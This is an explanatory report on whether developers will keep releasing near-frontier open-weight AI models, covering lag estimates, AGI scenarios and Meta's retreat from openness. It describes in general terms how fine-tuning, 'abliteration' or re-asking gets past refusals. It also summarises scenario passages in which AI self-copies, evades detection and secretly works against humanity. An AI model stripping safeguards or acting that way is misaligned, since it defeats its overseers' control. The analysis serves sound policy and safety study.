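# Whether developers will keep releasing near-frontier open-weight AI models

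## What open weights are and how close they are to the frontier

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, usually called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them until the model's output fits its training data, so they hold whatever the model has learned. A large language model has billions or trillions of weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion. A closed model's weights stay private, so users can reach it only through its developer's service or through hosts the developer has approved. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, though Amazon, Meta and the French company Mistral also publish weights.

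Many scenarios of advanced AI assume that companies will stop publishing model weights before models become dangerous, either by choice or because governments forbid it. How much would have to change for that to happen depends on what publishing weights does and how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

### What a download allows

Someone who pays for a closed model sends text to the developer's machines, so the developer can log the exchange, block it, close the account, or change or retire the model. The developer can't do any of this to someone who runs the weights on their own machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the benefits. Users can host the model privately, so that no data goes back to the provider, pay only for computing, and build on a model that no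 provider can alter or withdraw. Some safety research also needs the weights themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the political argument that an AI truly belongs to its user only if its weights are open, and that the same freedom lets criminals use it without a gatekeeper.

Users can also adapt the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training.

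A model that anyone can download may still be far too big for a home computer. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 2.8 terabytes. Most people who use a model of that size rent it from a hosting company. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, lists 19 hosts for this one in its Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*. The cost of infrastructure and computing was the most common complaint, at 27%, in the developer survey from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

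People often call such models "open source", which overstates what they get. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it. The equivalent for a model would include the training data and training code, which many "open" releases leave out, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Licences can also restrict use. Meta's Muse Spark Open comes with an acceptable-use policy and requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million a month, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms. For questions of risk, whether people can download the weights matters more than the licence, since a licence restrains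 only people who obey it or whom the developer can find and sue.

### Why a release is final

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". The weights are files, so once other people have copied them, the developer can't reverse the release by deleting the original. According to AISI, the developer gives up the ability to detect misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, choose who gets access, and withdraw the model. Closed developers rely heavily on classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs a downloaded model also controls the software around it, so they can leave the classifiers out.

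The remaining safeguards are inside the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove those refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also mentions "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and they add that standard tests often miss the change.

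Evaluators have not needed to go that far. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused one of its hacking tasks, AISI asked again a few times. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). CAISI did not alter the safeguards inside the weights, so it treats such results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, but the developers of those models can respond.

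A model without safeguards is still limited by its capabilities, so most of the argument over open weights is about how capable the published models are and how soon they will match today's closed models.

### How to measure the lag

The frontier at a given date is the set of most capable models that the public can use. Which model leads depends on the test. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on one index. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led another. A model is near-frontier if it trails the best closed models by no more than about a year in measured capability. The frontier lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

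The usual way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to compare the dates on which they reached the same score. If an open-weight model released on date *D* scores *S*, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least *S*, the lag is *D* − *T*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this formula. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to match its score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The lag drops when a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one, so two sound estimates made a month apart can differ by a month.

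A model's lag in months also doesn't show how far behind it is in ability. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, which put it 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 by yaroslavvb's estimate. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put Moonshot's July 2026 model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He wrote that the lag was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

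Single benchmarks are a noisy measure, and no evaluator runs every model on every test. Composite indices address this with item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation uses whatever results exist to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. CAISI uses the same approach, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance with 400 more points.

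Other indices are plain averages. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at a quarter each. The tests change from version to version, so old and new scores are not comparable. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57, but in November its stronger successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 46 on a newer version. Raschka therefore used the company's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

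Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is a poor guide to the lag, though several laws use it as a threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵, a figure it labels speculative. The two models score less than two points apart on Epoch's capability index. If the estimates are roughly right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 within six months using about an eleventh of the compute.

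### The estimates in late 2026

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, matched dates on an Epoch index built only from hacking tests. Mozilla found a lag of about 4.4 months using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. By Mozilla's fit, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

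| Source | Date | Ability measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Dec 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Raschka | Dec 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 175 days at release |
| Barry | Oct 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Sept 2026 | Length of task | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
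| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Leading open models since January | 4 months on average |

All of these lags are well under a year, so the best open-weight models are near-frontier by any of them. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released, which would make the true lag longer.

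The lag could be three months or closer to nine, and the estimate depends heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Part of the difference between public and private tests may come from developers training towards the public ones, or on their questions. Public tests may also be older and easier, so that all good models score near the top.

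Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, could add to the effect. A developer can do it without access to the stronger model's weights. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks its benchmark scores overstate its ability. Average scores also hide differences between tasks, as the newsletter Interconnects complains. Kimi K3 came first in a public vote on front-end code, ahead of every closed model tested, but The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in Epoch's FrontierMath set, far behind the leaders.

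Governments have measured hacking more closely than any other AI ability, but their estimates still differ somewhat. AISI found that open models' lag had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It put DeepSeek's V4-Pro five months behind on short tasks. Open models did worse in longer simulated attacks, but AISI treats these as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier* reproduces a CAISI text that puts DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind across five fields. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports the two institutes' joint tests, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

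The lag in general ability also shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the frontier at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in 2026. The lag is roughly three to seven months, and longer on private tests, but the evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate.

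### Three things "release continues" can mean

A forecast that developers will keep releasing open weights could mean only that they will keep releasing some weights. Even a company that publishes a small model for laptops every year and keeps everything else private would meet that standard.

The forecast could also mean that open models stay about as far behind closed ones as they are now. This is much more demanding, because open models would then have to improve as fast as closed ones. Or the forecast could be about an absolute level of capability. It would then mean that someone will publish the weights of a model above a dangerous-capability threshold, the point at which a developer or government says that an ability, for example in hacking or biology, calls for extra safeguards.

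Open models can fall further behind closed ones whether or not a government blocks dangerous releases. If closed models cross a dangerous capability threshold in January and the lag holds at six months, open weights with the same ability arrive in July. A government that wants to prevent this has to keep open models below the threshold. If it succeeds while closed models keep improving, the lag grows by a month every month, though developers can still release weaker open models. The lag could also grow to two years without any regulation, in which case dangerous open weights would still arrive, but later.

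Even if open models stay a constant distance behind closed ones, that lag is a poor measure of danger because their capabilities keep rising. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that earns Anthropic its revenue. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict its Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. They write for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI also used the model to produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

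The lag between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the best open-weight model from any developer, so most companies could stop releasing open weights without changing it. The exception is the leading open-weight developer, which in November 2026 was Moonshot, with 46 points on the Artificial Analysis index. The runner-up, Tencent's Hy4, had 35.

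## What AGI scenarios assume about open release

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Several groups have written scenarios of how it might arrive, some of them month by month. Most follow a few leading companies and their governments, and open-weight models drop out early or never appear. That could be right if companies choose to keep their strongest models private, if governments stop them from publishing, or if open models fall so far behind that nothing important depends on them. Some authors argue for one of these reasons. Others don't mention open weights, so readers have to work out whether the scenario would still hold if open models were available.

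### Open weights in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), which follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as its models take over more and more of its research. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, trails by about six months in mid-2026. Open weights come up once, in early 2026, when several public models, one of them open-weight, match or beat Agent-0, the model OpenBrain was offering in late 2025, and OpenBrain responds by releasing a better model.

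This prediction proved fairly accurate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 in January 2026, though both models probably took far less training compute than the 10²⁷ FLOP that AI 2027 specifies for Agent-0.

After that, "AI 2027" follows only closed models. In January 2027, OpenBrain finds that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself there and evade detection. Without any government order, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 private, partly because of the danger and partly because it would rather use the model for research. China steals Agent-2's weights a month later.

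AI 2027 describes a scenario in which OpenBrain starts selling access to Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, in July 2027. An outside evaluator fine-tunes the model on public data about biological weapons, after which it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for designing a bioweapon. The government believes that terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. But OpenBrain keeps the weights private, and the model resists misuse as long as it runs on the company's servers.

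From July 2027, the plot of *AI 2027* depends on nobody releasing the weights of a model as capable as Agent-3-mini, but not for long. In one of its two endings, the race continues and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task) arrives in December 2027. If open models trailed by six months, an open equivalent of Agent-3-mini would come out in January 2028, a month too late to matter much.

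That result depends almost entirely on how fast the scenario moves. According to AI 2027, the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. The five months between Agent-3-mini and superintelligence would then become twenty-five, and with the same six-month lag, open equivalents of Agent-3-mini would be in circulation for nineteen months before superintelligence. The lag might also grow if progress slowed, but real open models have stayed within roughly three to seven months of the frontier while progress was much slower than in the scenario's 2027.

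In a July 2025 note, Kokotajlo's team pushed its median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. AI Futures Project, the non-profit the team belongs to, published more timeline updates in December 2025 and in April and August 2026. How much open weights matter depends on the time between the first dangerous model and the superintelligence that is supposed to make it obsolete, so a later start doesn't by itself make them more important. The scenario's supplements cover timelines, takeoff speed and the goals AIs might have, but not open weights.

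OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2 is the closest *AI 2027* comes to showing a company retreat from open release, but OpenBrain had never published its weights. The scenario doesn't explain what happens to the open-weight developer that caught up with Agent-0.

### The objection, and Kokotajlo's reply

*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...* (2025) objects that such scenarios leave out open-source AI. The post wrongly says that *AI 2027* never mentions open models, apparently based on a search for "open source", whereas the scenario uses "open-weights". The post also reports that *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, another 2025 scenario, doesn't mention open models.

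The critic mainly argues that a lag delays a danger without removing it. In the ending of *AI 2027* where OpenBrain slows down, a model called Safer-3 can, by February 2028, plan the release of "mirror life", an organism built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. In the scenario, this would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models lag by one year, anyone could download a model with that ability in February 2029. Many more people would have it than the handful of companies and governments in the story, and some would want to do harm or would run it without safeguards. The critic adds that slowing down could make this worse, because the world would wait longer for superintelligent AI that could police such misuse.

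Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the team had thought about open models a little but had very limited space, and he gave an answer he wasn't confident in. For 2025–2027, he expected open models to be too weak to design a supervirus on their own, and he thought few groups wanted to build one. He said he would worry a lot more if someone could show him, say, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise. For 2028, he thought a minor company might release the equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model, though the obvious risks might deter the company. He expected that many superintelligences would by then be working in the economy and the military. They would probably find any terrorist group that was building a bioweapon, and they would know how to limit the damage if mirror life did get out. He thought a model that was a year behind during an intelligence explosion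 would be irrelevant.

This is a real argument, but Kokotajlo made it only after publication. It depends heavily on the superintelligences arriving before the dangerous open model and being on humanity's side. In the race ending, they arrive in time but secretly work against humanity. In the slowdown ending, they are on humanity's side, but the slowdown gives open models more time to catch up.

The case for ignoring open weights is stronger if the only question is who builds superintelligence first. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, was among those who objected to OpenAI's 2016 plan to be open. At the time, he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could run a frontier lab. Training now takes so much computing power that most people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it much. That limits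 what they can contribute to a race, but it doesn't stop them from misusing the model.

### *Situational Awareness* and the fading of open source

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by 2027 and explicitly argued that open-source models would fall behind and fade, because American companies would gain a durable lead by keeping their best algorithms secret. That lead depends on the algorithms staying secret, but in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* he complains that the leading companies treat security as an afterthought and are practically handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. He contrasts them with the physicists who wanted to keep their results on nuclear fission from the Nazis.

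So his plot depends on the lag much more than *AI 2027* does. If China can download a model nearly as good as the best American one, guarding the American weights achieves less.

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) graded eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions and marked only this one wrong. The scorecard, drafted with a lot of help from Claude, put open models 3–6 months behind the frontier at a fraction of the price. Most of the measurements from 2026 agree. Some of the catching up probably came from distillation, and so from American progress. The scorecard counts this against Aschenbrenner, because keeping the weights secret doesn't protect the lead if rivals can copy a frontier model's abilities cheaply through its public service.

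One commenter thought "wrong" was too harsh, arguing that open models were still far behind the frontier and that investors were investing heavily in the closed companies, presumably because they expected the lead to last. The scorecard's author conceded that the closed companies could have a durable advantage even if open source didn't fade. But Aschenbrenner wanted to deny China the capability, and if a similar model can be downloaded some months later, secrecy only delays China's access.

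The author also set conditions for reopening the verdict. One is that the lag grows beyond about 18 months for two frontier generations in a row. The other is that distillation turns out to explain much of the open models' performance and someone finds a lasting way to block it. Neither had happened by December 2026. The verdict seems fair for the period it covers. But open models could still fall behind once AI does most of the research, which is when Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both expect the leaders to pull away.

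### Scenarios in which governments step in

Neither scenario includes a law against publishing weights, but in *AI 2027* the government gains control over who can train large models. A comment quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* cites the slowdown ending, where the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. If any of those companies had been publishing weights, the shutdown would end that too, but only as a side effect, and it wouldn't affect a developer in China.

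In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, governments act early and deliberately. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the team doesn't think people can avoid superintelligence altogether, but does think they can delay it until the world is ready.

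*A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. The deal has to bind everyone who could train a frontier model, including those who publish weights, because Plan A can't assume that open models are irrelevant. A lag of six months hardly matters over ten years, and if closed models stopped improving while open developers carried on, the open models would catch up within months.

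The same deal would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. *Total research transparency would be nice* defends this by arguing that people could then learn which research is dangerous and stop doing it. Publishing an algorithm differs from publishing weights because a rival would still have to train a model, and the deal would regulate that training. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan, predicting that attempting it would miss its own goals and destroy other things the critic cares about.

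A month later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* addressed what the United States could do alone. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil from or steal, and weaker algorithms to steal. If that is right, progress in the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, would slow along with the closed frontier. How much it would slow depends on how much of it comes from distillation, which nobody outside the companies knows.

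One of the team's proposals would let American companies use an AI model for their own AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. By most estimates, open-weight models are less than nine months behind the frontier. Unless the rule also slowed Chinese developers, they could do research with open models about as good as, or better than, any that their American competitors could legally use for it.

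### Scenarios in which open models stay important

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios, charted by how fast AI progresses and how few developers control the most advanced systems. Open models do well in the slowest scenario, "The Plateau". In it, models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026, partly because good training data has run short. American investment stalls, and Europe builds on open-source models. By 2027 the frontier has moved to smaller, cheaper models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities. Open models matter in this scenario because closed companies have run out of ways to get ahead, not because anyone decided to keep open models going.

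Frontier models did not plateau, and by June 2026 they scored about 83% on a benchmark of professional knowledge work, according to the scorecard. Open models still kept up, which is evidence against the assumption that they could do so only if the frontier stalled.

Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* also assumes that open release will continue. The paper is about whether democracies or authoritarian states will lead in AI by 2028, and it counts Chinese open weights among the dangers. It argues that Chinese companies often publish models that people could use for hacking or making weapons, and that anyone can remove whatever safeguards those models have. Anthropic competes with these companies, but its paper at least doesn't assume they will stop voluntarily.

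None of these scenarios describes in any detail a company that used to publish its best weights deciding to stop. The closest is Kokotajlo's remark that the risks might deter a minor company in 2028.

### When dangerous open weights should arrive

If nothing stops the release of open-weight models and they lag closed models by *L* months, an open-weight model should pass a given test about *L* months after the first closed model does.

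Claude Mythos Preview first beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network in April 2026. If open models lag by six months (*L* = 6), one should have done the same in October 2026, and if they lag by twelve (*L* = 12), one should do so in April 2027. The institute's own estimate of the lag in hacking is 4–7 months, which gives August to November 2026.

October has passed, apparently without a published result of an open-weight model beating that network. That would fit the institute's July finding that open models do worse in long simulated attacks. Open-weight models were early on a different measure, the ability to build complete exploits, which GLM-5.3 had about five months after Mythos Preview.

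The missing result could mean that the lag is longer for this kind of attack, or that evaluators haven't run the test on the newest open models or haven't published what they found. April may also be the wrong starting date, because most estimates of the lag compare open models with closed ones that the public can use, and Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations. Claude Fable 5 was public in June. If it was the first public model able to beat the network, the dates move to December 2026 and June 2027. Restricting a model may also lengthen the lag, because fewer people can distil from it.

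### Alexander's prediction of a ban after a disaster

In August 2026 Alexander predicted that no government would step in before such a model came out. In his view the public hates paying to prevent a disaster but overreacts once one has happened, as with 9/11 and Covid. Anyone who pushed for a ban in advance would also face a strong coalition. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies had signed an open letter in favour of open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), in which they argued that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem. Parts of the Trump administration were hostile to open weights because the best open-weight models were Chinese, but they had not asked for a full ban.

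In the Astral Codex Ten scenario, a limited disaster happens next. Criminals use an open model for hacking and do billions of dollars' worth of damage, or someone mails anthrax and kills two people instead of one. Scott Alexander expects the first disaster to be small because AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and because most bioterrorists have been inept. The median attack by a non-state group in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one.

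Alexander expects the government to panic and ban open weights long before hacking brings down the internet or biological attacks wipe out towns. He would be shocked if supporters of open weights managed to avoid even a small disaster, but he sees enough value in open models to let them try. He also advises people who worry about AI takeover not to campaign for a ban now, because he thinks they would lose and use up political capital they need for dangers that come without warning.

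He also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attacks between the time AI can double an attack's effectiveness and the time it can multiply it by a thousand. In that case, the first attack would be catastrophic.

How likely that is depends on how often people try and how long the interval lasts. If attempts come at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). With a six-month interval, the chance of no warning is about 61% at one attempt a year and about 14% at four. These rates are only illustrations, but they show why it matters that Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. He also thinks hacking alone will alarm people enough. That point is more convincing, since criminals hack people every day, but it assumes that a government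 alarmed by hacking would also restrict models because of biology, or would ban open weights altogether.

Governments sometimes act before a disaster happens. The AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict two closed models because of their hacking ability. Restricting them was easier than banning open weights would be, because one American company controlled the models and could restore access later.

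The ban might also achieve less than Alexander's account suggests. It could stop new releases and make hosting companies drop a model, but people would keep the copies they had, including copies of the model that caused the disaster. And an American ban wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, unless China adopted one too. It is plausible that a government will react quickly, but much less certain that it would do so in time to keep the next, more dangerous model off the internet.

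### Forecasts of open release

Forecasts about open weights are hard to compare because they predict different things. The State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* explains the report's forecast, made after OpenAI's open-weight release of August 2025, that a major AI lab "leans back into open-sourcing frontier models" and does so "to win over the current US administration". The forecast would clearly come true if a major frontier lab released, or committed to release, a frontier or near-frontier model and explicitly presented the decision as a matter of American competitiveness, access to policymakers or national AI strategy. OpenAI's 2025 models don't count, because they came before the forecast and were a tier below the frontier.

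The forecast is about why a developer releases a model as well as whether it does. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out in December 2026, which is close enough on capability. To count, it would also need Amazon to be a major frontier lab and to have given the right reason for the release. If a company released an equally good model just to sell more computing, the forecast would fail, though the weights would pose the same risk.

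The State of AI Report also lists a forecast that an open-source model will beat OpenAI's o1 "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". This forecast is much easier to meet because o1 is a fixed target and open models keep improving. It would come true even if open models fell several years behind closed ones.

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open developers to keep pace with closed ones on well-established benchmarks. He is surprised that closed companies, which have far more computing power for training and research, hadn't pulled further ahead by mid-2026. He also thinks closed models are more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. If he is right about both, the lag measured by benchmarks could stay at a few months while the lag in practical usefulness remained longer.

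## Meta's retreat from open weights and its partial return

Meta published its best weights for years and then stopped, which hardly any scenario includes. It began releasing the Llama models in 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, became the best-known corporate advocate of open weights. In April 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, and kept the weights private. In October it published the weights of a later version of Muse Spark, three days after launching a stronger model whose weights it kept private.

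Governments had come to rely on Llama. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) looked at government-backed language models outside the United States and China that build on someone else's open weights. Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 disclosed uses of a base model, and Mistral, the next most common, accounted for 7. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Greece's Krikri are built on Llama.

| Date | Model | Weights |
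|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Published |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Published |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Private |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Private |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Published |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Private at launch, later release undecided |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Private |
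| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 | Published |

### The argument for openness in 2024

In a July 2024 letter released with Llama 3.1 405B, Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI "represents the world's best shot at harnessing this technology". The blog Intelligibberish criticized him over this line when Muse Spark turned out to be closed.

Zuckerberg also argued in the letter that open models would benefit others. Developers could adapt them, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, he argued that large institutions running the same models could keep smaller bad actors in check. He doubted that closing American models would keep them from China, because it could steal the weights.

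The rest was about Meta's interests. Meta didn't want to build its products on a competitor's closed platform, as it had been forced to do with Apple's phones. In 2024 it could also afford to give models away, because selling access to them wasn't its business. By October 2026, however, Meta was charging $4 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) for Muse Wonder.

### The rules Meta wrote for itself

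In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which set out when a model would be too dangerous to release. Meta committed to stop developing a model if it reached the "critical" level and nothing could reduce the risk. In April 2026 the company rewrote the document as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version softens this commitment by letting Meta continue developing a critical model if it judges the catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels".

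The process starts from threat scenarios, such as a small group with low or moderate skill carrying out complex biological or chemical work. Meta usually tests a version of the model without safeguards to see how much it would help.

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Meta can deploy it.
- **High:** deployment could substantially contribute to one. Meta must first add safeguards, and show that they bring the risk down to moderate.
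- **Critical:** deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and nothing can reduce the risk in the planned setting, or developing the model could itself contribute to one.

Either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves the deployment. Alexandr Wang, who has been Chief AI Officer since 2025, also runs the lab that builds the models.

In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta wrote that the same standards apply to open models, closed models and models reached through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use them. In practice, the standards are much harder for open models to meet. If two models are equally dangerous without safeguards and both count as high risk, Meta can screen and monitor the use of the closed one, but the open one has only safety training, which users can remove. So the same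 model can meet the standards as a closed product and fail them as a download. The framework accounts for this by requiring Meta to update its published risk report when a model moves from closed to open.

Meta's framework covers outcomes that people can't currently bring about without general-purpose AI. On a literal reading, Meta can't dismiss a danger just because a rival's open model already poses it. But its reviewers also consider how other relevant models performed in tests, which leaves some room for arguments about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible.

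### Llama 4 and the 2025 letter

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and previewed a much larger third, Behemoth. VentureBeat describes mixed reviews of the launch and, eventually, admissions that Meta had gamed benchmarks. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth's release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. By that account, Behemoth's weights stayed private because the model was disappointing. A year later, Meta still called Llama 4 Maverick its previous model.

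Zuckerberg then rebuilt Meta's AI work. In June 2025 the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its co-founder Wang, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta also offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

At the end of July Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", his name for very capable AI that works for individuals. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but he warned that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

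Any explanation of the retreat has to account for the timing of this letter, in which Zuckerberg reserved the right to close models before Meta had a model that gave it a safety reason to. Meta's newest model at the time was Llama 4, which was far from dangerous superintelligence, and the safety report on Muse Spark was still more than eight months away.

### The closed Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in its app and on its website. Other companies could use it only through a private preview, which made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold (Fortune, 2026). Meta hoped to open later versions, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include "new open source models".

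The claim that a safety review found Muse Spark unfit for open release comes from Wang. Chavez reports him saying that the model had gone through internal reviews and "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". The review itself, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, reaches the narrower conclusion that the model is approved for use inside Meta AI, the company's assistant.

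Its findings support Wang, though. Without safeguards, Muse Spark reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons. It knew much more biology than human experts and was much better at troubleshooting laboratory work, and Meta could not rule out that it would substantially help an attacker. Hacking was a much smaller concern. Muse Spark solved 65% of the tasks on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%.

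Meta brought the biological and chemical risk down to moderate by training the model to refuse, detecting and deterring people who kept trying, and monitoring users over longer periods. The model refused 98% of one set of biology prompts and over 99% of prompts on chemical agents. But Meta measured these rates on the deployed system, and someone who downloaded the weights would get the refusal training without the monitoring.

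The report also leaves out tests in which someone fine-tunes the model for harmful purposes, because Meta assumed that users wouldn't have the weights. That is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot, but it means that the report's tests couldn't have cleared Muse Spark for open release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) included this qualification when it described the model as within safe margins "given its deployment context".

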